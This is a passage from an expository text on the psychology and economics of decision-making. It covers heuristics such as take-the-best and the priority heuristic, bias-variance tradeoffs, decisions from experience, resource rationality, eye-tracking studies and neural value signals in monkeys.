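A cue's validity is the number of correct inferences it gives, divided by the number of pairs in which it allows an inference. Having a football team in the top division has a validity of 0.87, so when only one of two cities has such a team, that city is the larger in 87% of cases. The table compares two cities on four of the nine cues.

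| Cue | Validity | Dortmund | Magdeburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no |
| Top-division football team | 0.87 | yes | no |
| State capital | 0.77 | no | yes |
| University | 0.71 | yes | yes |

The first cue doesn't distinguish Dortmund from Magdeburg but the second does, so she stops there and infers that Dortmund is larger, without considering that Magdeburg is a state capital. She is right, since Dortmund has more than twice as many people. The same procedure leads her to infer that Leverkusen is larger than Dresden because Leverkusen has the football team, but Dresden has more than three times its population.

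Someone who combined the cues by Bayes's rule would also choose Dortmund. If she had no other information and treated the cues as independent, the football team would give odds of 0.87 to 0.13, or 6.7 to 1, in Dortmund's favour. The state capital would give odds of 0.77 to 0.23, or 3.3 to 1, in Magdeburg's. Together they give odds of 2 to 1 in Dortmund's favour, or a probability of 67%.

The two people give the same answer, but their confidence could differ. Suppose a bet pays €10 if Dortmund is larger and costs €30 if it isn't. Someone who values every euro equally should take it only if her probability is above 75%. If the user of take-the-best treats the validity of her deciding cue, 87%, as her probability, she takes the bet, while the person who combined the cues declines. Take-the-best only selects an answer, so it needs some addition to supply the probabilities that expected utility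 theory uses.

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the rule more widely in 1999, on 20 real data sets. The tasks included judging which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, which of two professors earned more, and which of two mammal species slept longer. Half of the data sets came from a textbook on multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighting and adding predictors. The researchers repeatedly split each set at random, fitted every method to one half, and tested it on both halves. Tallying, the third method, counts the cues in favour of each option, weighting them equally.

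| Method | Cues looked up, on average | Correct on the half used for learning | Correct on the new half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted known cases best but predicted new ones worst, which surprised people in the field. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that when they asked audiences at talks how close take-the-best would come to regression, experienced decision theorists always guessed it would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse.

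The advantage in prediction is only three points, and part of it comes from the set-up. Take-the-best needs yes-or-no cues, so the researchers had split numerical predictors, such as a school's average writing score, into high and low, which removed information that regression could have used. When they let the methods use the original numbers, take-the-best and regression predicted about equally well, even though take-the-best ignores most of the cues and regression uses them all.

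### Bias and variance

Regression did worse on new cases because it had overfitted. It adjusted its weights to accidents of the sample as well as to lasting patterns. Statisticians analyse the problem by dividing a method's expected squared error into parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

A method applied to many samples from the same environment produces many estimates. Bias is the gap between the average estimate and the truth. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average. Noise is the variation that no method could predict.

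Suppose a flexible method is right on average, but its estimates have a standard deviation of 20. Leaving noise aside, its expected squared error is 0 + 20² = 400. A rigid method's estimates are 10 too low on average, but their standard deviation is only 5. Its error is 10² + 5² = 125, so it does better despite its bias. With samples four times as large, each variance would typically fall to a quarter. The flexible method would then do better, with an error of 100 compared with about 106 for the rigid method.

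Take-the-best is a rigid method that learns only the order of the cues and ignores how they relate to one another, whereas regression estimates a weight for each cue in light of all the others. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that people who must generalize from a few examples can therefore be better off with biased, specialized heuristics. On their account, people in such environments would gain nothing from a more complex strategy, even if gathering information and thinking took no effort. This is a stronger defence of heuristics than the usual one, that they save effort while losing only a little accuracy.

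The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that bias and variance add up in this way only when error is measured as squared distance from the truth. In the city task an answer is either right or wrong, and bias and variance then combine multiplicatively. A person could underestimate the difference in population between Dortmund and Magdeburg by 200,000 and still pick the right city. The general lesson about overfitting still holds, but the additive formula doesn't measure how much take-the-best gains from its simplicity.

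Some environments also let people ignore information without adding bias. Suppose the best linear rule gives three cues weights of 4, 2 and 1. A city that has only the first cue scores higher than a city that has only the other two, since 4 is more than 2 + 1. Later cues can never outweigh an earlier one, so take-the-best always agrees with the linear rule. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the later cues together could outweigh the first. Even then, take-the-best agrees with the linear rule if one city is at least as good as the other on every cue.

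Ortmann and Spiliopoulos describe these conditions and one weaker version, and report that Özgür Şimşek found them very common in 51 real data sets. In the median data set, a rule using one cue at a time did as well as a linear rule in about 90% of cases. Since the heuristic has little or no extra bias in such environments, its lower variance usually makes it more accurate than the linear rule.

These results show that take-the-best is a good rule for many environments, but not that people use it. *Fast, frugal, and rational* (Chater, Oaksford and colleagues, 2003) used simulations to compare it on the city task with models that psychologists use for other kinds of thinking, including a neural network, decision trees, and models that compare a new case with remembered ones. Take-the-best performed well but not noticeably better than the others, so its success gives no strong reason to prefer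 it as an account of what people do.

### The priority heuristic

Take-the-best is a rule for judging facts. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed a similar rule for choosing between gambles. They objected that theorists had responded to Allais and later critics by keeping the weighted sum and adjusting its inputs each time people's choices contradicted it. Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, call this a repair programme. They consider prospect theory no more realistic as an account of thinking than expected utility theory, since both assume that people multiply and add.

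For two gambles in which nobody can lose money, the steps of the priority heuristic are:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, choose the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble whose minimum is less likely.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

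Under the heuristic, people round the threshold in step 1 to a number such as 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50. For losses, they compare the minimum losses first and prefer the smaller one. Brandstätter and colleagues based the order of the steps on earlier research and an experiment with 41 students. The students chose between gambles such as a 50% chance of €500 and a 10% chance of €2,500, and on average 81% preferred the likelier prize to the bigger one. The researchers set the thresholds at a tenth as an informed guess and then kept them fixed.

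The next table applies the steps to the two questions in which Kahneman and Tversky found the common-ratio effect. A tenth of 4,000 is 400, which rounds to 500.

| Step | 3,000 for certain, or 4,000 at 80% | 3,000 at 25%, or 4,000 at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum gains | 3,000 and 0 differ by more than 500: take the 3,000 | Both are 0: go on |
| Probabilities of the minimum gains | Not needed | 75% and 80% differ by less than 10 points: go on |
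| Maximum gains | Not needed | 4,000 is higher: take the gamble on 4,000 |

A person who follows these steps makes the majority choice in both questions. She switches from the safer option to the riskier one without multiplying anything, and without overweighting or underweighting any probability. So a psychologist who says that people overweight small probabilities is interpreting their choices on the assumption that they multiply.

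The heuristic also gives the usual answers to Allais's questions. In the first, the minimum gains are 100 million and 0, far enough apart that it selects the sure prize. In the second, both minimum gains are 0 and their probabilities, 89% and 90%, are too close, so it selects the gamble with the larger prize. But it cannot explain the opposite switch that Starmer found, because it selects the safer option in both of his questions. It does so in the first because of the minimum gains, and in the second because the chances of winning nothing, 80% and 90%, are just far enough apart.

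Brandstätter and colleagues tested the heuristic on 260 problems from four earlier studies. These were Kahneman and Tversky's two papers, Lola Lopes and Gregg Oden (1999), which used gambles with five possible outcomes, and Ido Erev and colleagues (2002), which used randomly generated gambles. The table gives the share of problems in which each theory predicted the majority's choice. For cumulative prospect theory, one column uses parameters estimated from other studies, and the last uses parameters fitted to the same choices.

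| Source of the problems | Problems | Priority heuristic | Prospect theory, predicting | Prospect theory, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky, 1979 | 14 | 100% | 64% | no estimate |
| Lopes and Oden | 90 | 87% | 73% | 87% |
| Tversky and Kahneman, 1992 | 56 | 89% | 79% | 91% |
| Erev and colleagues | 100 | 85% | 82% | 99% |

Across all the problems, the heuristic predicted 87% of the majority choices and prospect theory predicted 77%. The last two columns show overfitting in theories of choice. Prospect theory can fit nearly all the choices between random gambles when its parameters are set after those choices are known, but with parameters estimated from other data it does no better than the heuristic.

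The comparison is less favourable to the heuristic than it looks. Its inventors already knew the famous results when they designed it, so its perfect score on the 1979 problems is not a prediction in the ordinary sense. The heuristic is also scored as correct whenever it picks the more popular option, so if it predicts a gamble that 65% of people choose, it counts as right despite being wrong about the other 35%.

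The priority heuristic predicts poorly when one gamble is clearly better on average. Erev's set included a choice between a 74% chance of 88 and an 86% chance of 19. The expected values are 65.1 and 16.3, and most people took the first. The heuristic selects the second, because the chances of winning nothing, 26% and 14%, differ by more than 10 percentage points. Brandstätter and colleagues tested the heuristic on another 450 problems. Where the two expected values were nearly equal, it beat every rival theory by at least 16 percentage points. Where one was about six times the other, it was right only slightly more than half the time. Once the ratio exceeded about two, the rival theories did better, and predicting that people would choose the higher expected value did about as well as the best of them.

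*An empirical test of the priority heuristic against cumulative prospect theory* (Glöckner and Betsch, 2008) found the same weakness in individuals' choices. The heuristic predicted them well when it favoured the gamble with the higher expected value, but very badly when it favoured the one with the lower.

A more direct test is to change each feature separately and measure its effect. Under the priority heuristic, probabilities should make no difference once the minimum gains are far enough apart. In the experiments reported in *How to study cognitive decision algorithms*, the probability of the worst outcome had a strong effect, especially when the worst outcomes were far apart. The heuristic's predictions were about as accurate as guessing, even though participants largely agreed with one another. Eye-movement studies, such as *The Dynamics of Decision Making in Risky Choice*, test the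 heuristic's steps themselves.

Michael Birnbaum used urns of coloured marbles to show a further problem for the priority heuristic. In one urn, 85 marbles win $100, 10 win $50, and 5 of another colour also win $50. In the other, 85 win $100, 10 of another colour also win $100, and 5 win $7. Of his participants, 63% preferred the second urn, but only 20% did when he gave marbles with equal prizes the same colour, which left the chances unchanged. The priority heuristic selects the first urn both times, since a minimum of $50 is far better than one of $7. Expected utility theory can't explain the change either.

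The heuristic predicts that preferences among some gambles will form a cycle, violating transitivity, which no theory with a fixed value for each gamble can predict. In 1969, Tversky showed people five gambles, ranging in small steps from a 29% chance of $5.00 to a 46% chance of $4.00. The probabilities of neighbouring gambles differ too little to matter, so someone using the heuristic takes the larger prize. The probabilities at the two ends differ by 17 percentage points, so there she takes the likelier prize. The majority choices in Tversky's experiment followed this pattern. Between 65% and 75% of people preferred the larger prize in each neighbouring pair, and 63% preferred the $4.00 gamble to the $5.00 one.

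But a majority's preferences can be cyclic even when no individual's are. If one person ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A and another C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Tversky's averages are all low enough to have come from a group of people with transitive preferences, so only individuals' choices can show whether anyone violated transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that reassessments of that evidence have challenged the long-standing view that people often do.

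Even if the priority heuristic described people's choices, the argument that take-the-best is rational would not apply to it. Take-the-best is used for judgments that can be right or wrong, such as which of two cities is larger, and ignoring cues can help because nobody knows the best weights for them. In a stated gamble, the prizes and probabilities are given exactly, so there is nothing to overfit. If success means winning as much money as possible on average, no rule does better than choosing the gamble with the higher expected value. Someone who uses the priority heuristic here would have to justify it by the effort it may save or the disappointment it may avoid, and either reason again raises the question of how much she values that benefit.

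### Choosing from experience

Outside the laboratory, people are seldom told the odds. A driver learns how risky a road is by using it. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared choices based on stated odds with choices based on experience. Half of their participants read descriptions of gambles in the usual way. The others saw two buttons on a screen, each of which showed a random outcome from one gamble when pressed. They could press the buttons as often as they liked before making a single choice that counted. Two of the problems had the same odds as Kahneman and Tversky's pair, with prizes of 3 and 4.

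| Choice | Took the chance of 4 after reading the odds | Took the chance of 4 after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for certain, or 4 at 80% | 36% | 88% |
| 3 at 25%, or 4 at 20% | 64% | 44% |

People who read the odds switched in the usual direction, while those who sampled switched in the opposite direction. In the first problem, the rare event is the gamble's 20% chance of paying nothing, which deterred very few people after sampling. In another problem, people chose between a 2.5% chance of 32 and a 25% chance of 3. Among those who read the odds, 64% chose the 2.5% chance, compared with only 12% of those who sampled. Prospect theory's inflated weights for small probabilities therefore describe how people respond to printed odds, but may not describe how they respond to rare events in general.

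Small samples explain much of the difference. Participants typically pressed the buttons about 15 times, or seven or eight times for each gamble. In seven draws, the chance of never seeing an event with a probability of 2.5% is 0.975⁷, or 84%. For an event with a probability of 20%, the chance of seeing it once or not at all is 58%, although the average is 1.4 times. So most people's samples contained too few rare events. Someone who saw a 4 on all seven draws and then chose it over a certain 3 did what expected utility theory requires given what she had reason to believe, and her choice looks like a mistake only to an experimenter who knows the true odds.

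Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined the later studies in a 2018 meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They found that the gap is robust, that small samples are its largest cause, and that it also depends on the structure of the problem. But a gap remained when sampling error was practically absent, and for choices between a safe and a risky option there were signs that people weight probabilities differently after sampling. Unrepresentative samples therefore can't account for every departure from expected utility.

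People might also have good reasons to sample so little. A small sample tends to exaggerate the difference between two options, which makes the choice easier, and it takes less time to collect. Whether seven draws are enough depends on how serious a mistake would be.

When people have no sample to learn from, they may infer the odds from the prize. Timothy Pleskac and Hertwig argued in 2014 that large rewards tend to be unlikely wherever people compete for them, as when betting at a racetrack or submitting papers to academic journals. In a fair bet, the chance of winning equals the stake divided by the total paid out, so a €2 ticket that pays €100 should win one time in 50. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos report later experiments in which this relationship between risk and reward influenced participants' choices even when they could see the probabilities. If people habitually treat a big prize as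 a sign of long odds, an experimenter who changes a prize without stating the odds may also change participants' beliefs about their chance of winning.

Researchers have recently begun using computers to search for the rules people follow when they learn from rewards. In *Discovering Cognitive Strategies with Tiny Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar trained networks with only one to four units on the choices of individual people and animals. These networks often predicted choices better than the standard psychological models did, and as well as much larger networks. This suggests that simple processes can account for a lot of learned choice, though not necessarily the ones psychologists had proposed.

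### Resource rationality

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths put the cost of thinking into the theory itself in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). They hold that people make roughly the best use of limited time, memory and computation. Out of all the procedures that a person's brain can carry out, the resource-rational one has the highest value of:

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and computation

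Suppose a person can make a full calculation, which gives the right answer 75% of the time and takes effort worth €1, or use a heuristic, which is right 71% of the time and takes effort worth €0.30. For a prize of €10, the calculation is worth 7.50 − 1.00 = €6.50 and the heuristic 7.10 − 0.30 = €6.80, so they should use the heuristic. For a prize of €100, the calculation is worth €74 and the heuristic €70.70, so they should calculate. Gigerenzer and Brighton say this trade-off between accuracy and effort is often unnecessary. The same comparison covers their cases too, since a heuristic that takes less effort and is more accurate is the better choice whatever the prize.

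Resource rationality can predict what looks like a bias. People who estimate a number often start from an initial figure, called an anchor, and adjust too little, as Lichtenstein and Slovic thought their participants did when pricing bets. If every further adjustment takes time and improves the estimate by less than the one before, it makes sense to stop short. Lieder and colleagues tested this in 2018 by separately varying the penalties for taking longer and for being wrong. Participants adjusted less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher. Resource rationality predicts the direction of both effects, but so would any theory on which people dislike effort and care about rewards. A stronger test would measure how much people lose through delay and error in one task and use that to predict how far they adjust in another.

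Chater and colleagues had already argued that Gigerenzer was wrong to set heuristics against rational norms. They distinguish rational calculation from rational description, much as others distinguish process models from as-if models. Aerodynamics explains why a bird's wing has a nearly optimal shape, but nobody supposes that the bird did the calculation. In the same way, they argue, rational norms explain why a simple heuristic succeeds.

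Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the success of take-the-best by bias and variance, two concepts from mathematical statistics. In *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors* (2018), Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved that take-the-best and tallying are limiting cases of Bayesian inference, in which a person starts with infinitely strong assumptions about the cues and no data can change them. Ordinary regression is the opposite extreme and makes no such assumptions. Models between the two did best in all their simulations, so giving some information less weight was better than ignoring it, at least when the amount of computation didn't matter.

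This makes rational norms useful to a scientist explaining a heuristic, but it doesn't show that the person using the heuristic reasons with those norms. If natural selection or years of practice fitted the heuristic to its environment, the person needn't represent any utilities or costs, just as the bird needn't know any physics. Within that environment, the results of her behaviour then match a normative theory, though she is only following the heuristic.

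Even the match in results may be uninformative. An analyst who finds that people don't behave optimally can revise their goal, redescribe their environment, or add a limit on their memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists moves of this kind among the standard responses to a failed rational analysis. With enough freedom to choose the penalties, an analyst can describe almost any behaviour as the best use of somebody's resources. Utilities that include every impulse and bias have the same problem. Resource rationality is informative about people only to the extent that researchers fix the penalties and the available procedures before they look at the behaviour. The anchoring experiment partly met this condition, because the experimenters set the penalties for time and errors themselves.

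### Selecting a heuristic

A similar problem arises for the view that people choose from a toolbox of heuristics to suit the task. A toolbox with one rule for taking the safer gamble and another for taking the riskier one can fit any choice between two gambles. The view makes predictions only when it specifies how people select a rule.

Brandstätter and colleagues considered two accounts of how people decide when to use their priority heuristic. In the first, a person estimates both expected values and uses the heuristic if neither is more than twice the other. But by then she has already done the multiplying and adding that the heuristic was supposed to make unnecessary, and could take the option with the higher expected value. In the second, she looks over the prizes and probabilities for one difference that is much larger than the rest, and uses the heuristic if she finds none. This is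 more plausible, but it means that she considers all the information before using a heuristic that ignores some of it.

A person choosing a heuristic by maximizing expected utility would have to estimate how well each one would do and how much effort it would take. Making those estimates also takes effort, so she would first have to decide whether they were worth making, and that decision would take effort too. Savage, who had worried about the person betting on a digit of π, wondered whether expected utility theory could account for the effort of thinking. He suspected that any attempt would lead to paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

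Learning is one way to stop the regress. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed in 2006 that people select strategies much as they learn other habits, by repeating those that have worked. In their experiments, participants repeatedly judged which of two companies was more creditworthy and found out each time whether they were right. A rule like take-the-best did better in some environments, and a rule that weighted and added all the cues did better in others. Participants gradually moved towards the rule that suited their environment. People who learn this way don't have to calculate the value of each strategy, but they do need regular feedback. They get little of it when they choose a career or a pension, so the theory explains those choices less well.

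Lieder and Griffiths suggested in 2017 that people also learn to predict, from the features of a new problem, how accurate and how slow each strategy will be. If people do this and compare the predictions, they would be using something like expected utility to choose a strategy, rather than to choose among the options themselves. A person who weighs accuracy against time when choosing a strategy could still violate the independence axiom when choosing between gambles.

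The best evidence so far comes from *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2024), by Paul Krueger, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues. They had a computer derive the best procedure for each of a wide range of environments, given a cost for gathering information. The resulting procedures included some known heuristics and others that psychologists had overlooked. In a very large experiment, people changed their strategies with the environment broadly as the theory predicted, but they did not always fully exploit the environment's structure. This is hard to reconcile with people applying one fixed rule everywhere. It is equally consistent with people weighing up methods before using them and with people having learned from experience which habits work where.

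## Records of how people reach a choice

Most of the evidence so far consists of choices and judgements, which several processes could have produced. To narrow the possibilities, researchers record what people look at and say while they decide, and how single brain cells respond in animals. These records can refute a theory only if the theory includes a claim about the process, and researchers disagree about which theories do.

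### Whether the theories describe a process

Behavioural economists often defend prospect theory as more realistic than expected utility theory. Berg and Gigerenzer reply that prospect theory is also an as-if model, because people who actually reasoned that way would have to do even more calculation than expected utility theory requires.

They find the same pattern in other models. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model of fairness, a person scores every possible division of money by her own share and by how far she is ahead of or behind others. In David Laibson's model of impatience, she scores every possible plan for future spending, with one added parameter that gives extra weight to the present. In both cases the economists kept the weighted sum, added new terms, and treated a better fit to the data as evidence about psychology.

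Supporters of heuristics offer the priority heuristic as a theory of the steps people actually take to reach a choice. Moscati (2024), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, agrees with them that prospect theory doesn't describe those steps, but argues that heuristics don't either. He argues that to apply expected utility theory, a person would have to imagine how satisfied she would be with each outcome, put a number on it, then multiply and add. Psychologists have found that ordinary people struggle with much simpler calculations. Prospect theory also requires her to subtract the weights of cumulative probabilities from one another, which even specialists find difficult.

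He adds that someone who converted a probability into a decision weight would know the true probability and still rely on the distorted one. This point is weak, because a person can see one of two equal lines as longer without having measured either, and might likewise experience a 5% chance as bigger than it is.

A defender of prospect theory could say that people do its calculations unconsciously. Moscati answers that nobody can observe unconscious steps by introspection, so the only support for them is that the model accounts for people's choices, as any successful as-if model does.

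The priority heuristic needs less arithmetic, but Moscati thinks it still needs too much. He objects that a person would have to compare the gambles' expected values to tell whether to use it, check whether one gamble dominates the other, and then work out whether the minimum gains differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize. We don't notice ourselves doing any of this. Simpler rules, such as taking the gamble with the better worst outcome, are easy to follow but predict choices badly.

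Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, who proposed the priority heuristic, had already answered part of this objection in 2008. In *Postscript*, a short reply to two critics, they say that people turn to the heuristic only after looking for an easier solution, which needn't involve expected values. For example, if two gambles have nearly the same prizes and one is much more likely to win, a person can ignore the prizes. She could also estimate at a glance whether two minimum gains are far apart. Moscati's objection therefore counts more against the exact thresholds than against the order of the steps.

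His case relies heavily on introspection, which is better evidence about some processes than about others. Someone who multiplies 3,000 by 0.8 in her head usually knows she is doing it, so the rarity of such experiences is good reason to think people seldom calculate deliberately. But people cannot observe how they judge the distance to a cup or work out the grammar of a sentence.

People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet none of them gave its position as a reason.

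Decision times, eye movements and brain activity can provide evidence about the unconscious steps behind a choice, as can the finished choice itself. Moscati allows that future evidence could make it plausible that some decision model describes how people actually choose. He doesn't consider as-if modelling a fault, because a fictional mechanism can still help economists organize their observations and predict what people do.

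### What people look at

Mouselab is a computer program that hides each prize and probability behind a box on the screen. A participant clicks on a box to see the number, and the program records which boxes she opens, in what order and for how long. An eye tracker records where her gaze rests, often hundreds of times a second, while all the numbers stay visible. Researchers have also used mouse tracking to study Newcomb's problem. Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard (2011) argue in *The role of process data in the development and testing of process models* that a process model should fit such records as well as people's choices.

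Someone who weights each prize by its probability should look back and forth between the prize and its probability within one gamble, while comparing gambles one feature at a time should lead people to look across gambles, such as from one minimum gain to the other. These eye movements are difficult to interpret because people using either strategy must first read the numbers.

Brandstätter and colleagues worked out what this implies for two gambles with two outcomes each, which together have eight numbers. They assumed that people first read one gamble and then the other, which takes seven moves, four of them between an outcome and its probability. A person who calculates weighted sums then goes through all the numbers again, for a total of 14 moves, eight of them between an outcome and its probability. A person who decides by the minimum gains makes only one more move after reading, for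 a total of eight, still with four between an outcome and its probability. Both people therefore make many moves within gambles, so a researcher has to count exactly how many.

In *Process Models Deserve Process Data*, Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen (2008) used Mouselab to test the priority heuristic. They broke the heuristic into steps of reading and comparing, and used these to predict, for example, that people would look at minimum outcomes more often and for longer than at maximum ones. Of their 28 tests, 11 significantly supported the heuristic, three significantly contradicted it, and 14 were inconclusive. Of the three failures, they gave most weight to the finding that participants moved between outcomes and their probabilities much more often than the heuristic could explain.

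They supported this with earlier studies in which people made more moves between outcomes and probabilities than across gambles, giving a ratio above 1. Brandstätter and colleagues replied that 1 is the wrong dividing line. If no one rereads anything, a person who works through each gamble makes four moves between outcomes and probabilities and one across gambles, a ratio of 4. A person who compares the gambles feature by feature makes two and four, a ratio of 0.5. If half of a group does each, the average of their individual ratios is 2.25, but the ratio of their total moves is 6 to 5, or 1.2. A ratio of 1.5 could therefore favour either side, depending on how the researcher calculated it.

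The type of record also affects how people appear to choose. In a 1983 study by Edward Russo and Barbara Dosher, people compared gambles feature by feature in about half of their eye movements but in over two thirds of their spoken reports. Spoken reports may exaggerate how often people use simple comparisons, because it is easier to say that one gamble pays more than to say how much more it would have to pay to make up for a lower chance of winning.

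Glöckner and Herbold (2011), in *An eye-tracking study on information processing in risky decisions*, gave participants 40 pairs of two-outcome gambles with no losses. They tested four theories' predictions about choices, decision times and eye movements. According to the working-paper version, *Information Processing in Decisions under Risk*, the results on every measure conflicted with the priority heuristic. Prospect theory predicted the choices well, but the decision times and eye movements indicated that people did not deliberately calculate weighted sums. Theories in which choice depends partly on fast, automatic processes explained the results better.

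Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues (2013), in *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, objected that most earlier tests had not compared the heuristic with a rival. The heuristic's three inventors were all co-authors. In their first experiment, 40 Berlin students used Mouselab to choose one gamble from each of 24 pairs with similar expected values. The table compares the students' moves with the two models' predictions. Its ranges cover problems in which the heuristic stops after one, two or three comparisons.

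| Move between boxes | Predicted for weighted sums | Predicted for the priority heuristic | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between an outcome and its own probability | 57% | 42–50% | 35–38% |
| Other moves within a gamble | 29% | 20–25% | 17–19% |
| Between the same feature of the two gambles | 14% | 25–33% | 23–26% |
| Any other move | 0% | 0% | 20–22% |

The observed figures were closer to the heuristic's predictions in every row where the models differ, but about a fifth of the moves fit neither model. On an overall measure of error, the heuristic scored 5.4, weighted sums 6.2 and random clicking 6.8. Only the heuristic was reliably better than random clicking.

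The number of times people opened each box supported neither model. Someone computing weighted sums would need to look at all the numbers equally often. Random clicking would produce the same pattern, but the students looked at outcomes more than at probabilities. They looked most at features on which the gambles differed a lot. Pachur and colleagues suggest that two similar numbers are easier to remember and need less checking. If so, researchers can't assume that people give more weight to whatever they look at most.

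The second experiment used 48 problems on which the two models predicted opposite choices. In half of them, the two gambles had similar expected values. In the rest, one gamble's expected value was five or six times the other's.

| | Similar expected values | Very different expected values |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that fit the priority heuristic | 62% | 25% |
| Choices that fit prospect theory | 38% | 75% |
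| Moves between the same feature of the two gambles | 21.7% | 18.9% |

Pachur and colleagues concluded that people use different strategies for hard and easy problems. Participants' clicks show only a small change in strategy, although their choices suggest a large one. If everyone had changed from weighted sums to the priority heuristic, the share of moves between options on the same feature should have risen from 14% to 30%.

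A single rule could also produce much of the change in choices. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the money she wins. She prefers a 50% chance of €20 to a 30% chance of €33, since 0.5 × √20 = 2.2 and 0.3 × √33 = 1.7. This problem is hard because the expected values are nearly equal. In an easy problem, she prefers a 74% chance of €88 to an 86% chance of €19, since 0.74 × √88 = 6.9 and 0.86 × √19 = 3.7. She uses the same rule both times, yet she agrees with the heuristic in the hard problem and disagrees with it in the easy one.

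The layout of the screen may have influenced these results. Johnson's team drew a line between the two gambles, and Glöckner and Herbold also grouped each outcome with its probability. Participants in both studies searched within gambles much more than those of Pachur and colleagues, who used neither device. Nobody has compared these displays in one experiment to isolate the effect of layout, but the difference is a reason not to assume that any one study's figures show how people naturally search.

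### Weighting without multiplying

Even if people don't calculate weighted sums, their choices might come close to matching them. In decision field theory, one of the theories of automatic choice that Glöckner and Herbold tested, a person's attention moves among the possible outcomes. Each moment adds a little support for the gamble that does better on the outcome she has in mind, and she chooses once one gamble is far enough ahead.

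Someone considering an 80% chance of winning 4,000 could reach its expected value, 3,200, by picturing a win four times out of five and averaging the amounts she pictures. She would only be adding and averaging, and the probability would enter through how often she pictured winning. If unlikely outcomes attract more attention than their probability warrants, the same process produces uneven weights like those in prospect theory.

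This explanation works only if probabilities direct attention. *Complex economic decisions from simple neurocognitive processes* (2023) illustrates why with two gambles. One offers a 99% chance of $100 and a 1% chance of $1, and the other offers a 1% chance of $100 and a 99% chance of $1. Both display the same four numbers, so a person who paid equal attention to each and added up her impressions would value the gambles equally, though the first is obviously better. She can tell which is better if seeing "99%" makes her look longer or more often at the $100 that goes with it.

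The paper tested this idea on 22,285 choices by 340 people in six mouse-tracking and eye-tracking experiments. Participants averaged between 21 and 36 clicks or eye movements per choice. For most of them, attention to one number depended on which number they had just seen, and models that included this dependence predicted choices better.

Choices provide separate evidence that people combine prizes and probabilities. In four studies, Birnbaum (2010) found that two changes, each too small to reverse a preference alone, together reversed it for most people. A rule that stops at the first large difference cannot explain this. For most participants, the effect of a prize also depended on its probability, as it would if they multiplied the two.

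A process like this matches expected utility theory more closely than an as-if model would, because the person actually gives likely outcomes more influence. The match isn't exact, since she never has to work out a total for each gamble, and what she happens to look at can change her choice.

All these experiments also show participants the probabilities on the screen. In a method called active information search, participants get only a brief description of a decision and must ask for anything else they want to know. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues report that participants often don't ask for probabilities, and instead ask how they could control the outcome or prevent the harm. Experiments with stated gambles may therefore make people seem more interested in probabilities than they are when they define a problem for themselves.

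### Value signals in single neurons

Eye movements show which information people take in, but not how they use it. Neuroscientists have looked for traces of this next stage in monkeys, because recording from single brain cells is much easier in monkeys than in people.

In *Neurons in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (2006), Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad offered monkeys choices between two juices in varying amounts. If a monkey is equally willing to take one drop of juice A or three drops of juice B, it values a drop of A three times as much as a drop of B. They recorded from more than 900 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. The activity of some neurons varied with the value of one of the juices on offer. The activity of others varied with the value of the juice the monkey chose, so one drop of A and three drops of B produced about the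 same response. The responses did not depend on where the offers appeared on the screen or which way the monkey had to move its eyes.

These neurons represent the values of different goods on a common scale, as a utility function does. This gives some support to mentalists such as Dietrich and List, because the scale that the researchers inferred from the monkeys' choices also described activity in the monkeys' brains. But every offer was certain, so the experiment did not test whether the monkeys weight values by probabilities.

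In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (2014), William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz had two monkeys choose between gambles and guaranteed amounts of juice, and used the choices to construct a utility curve for each monkey. The monkeys sought risk when the amounts were small and avoided it when they were larger. The curves also predicted how the monkeys would value new gambles.

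The researchers then recorded from dopamine neurons, which respond to the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to pay a small or a large amount. If the animal expects the gamble's expected utility and then gets the large amount, the difference is:

u(large) − ½ × [u(small) + u(large)] = ½ × [u(large) − u(small)]

For gambles with the same gap in millilitres of juice, the response should therefore be strongest where the utility curve is steepest. Stauffer and colleagues found this pattern, and also found that responses to unexpected juice outside the choice task followed the curve.

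This is impressive evidence for a utility scale in the brain, since the researchers had derived the curve from other choices. But the neurons responded when the juice arrived, after the monkey had chosen. And an animal can come to expect a gamble's expected utility without multiplying anything by a probability. It only has to correct its expectation V by a small fraction α of each surprise:

new V = old V + α × (utility received − old V)

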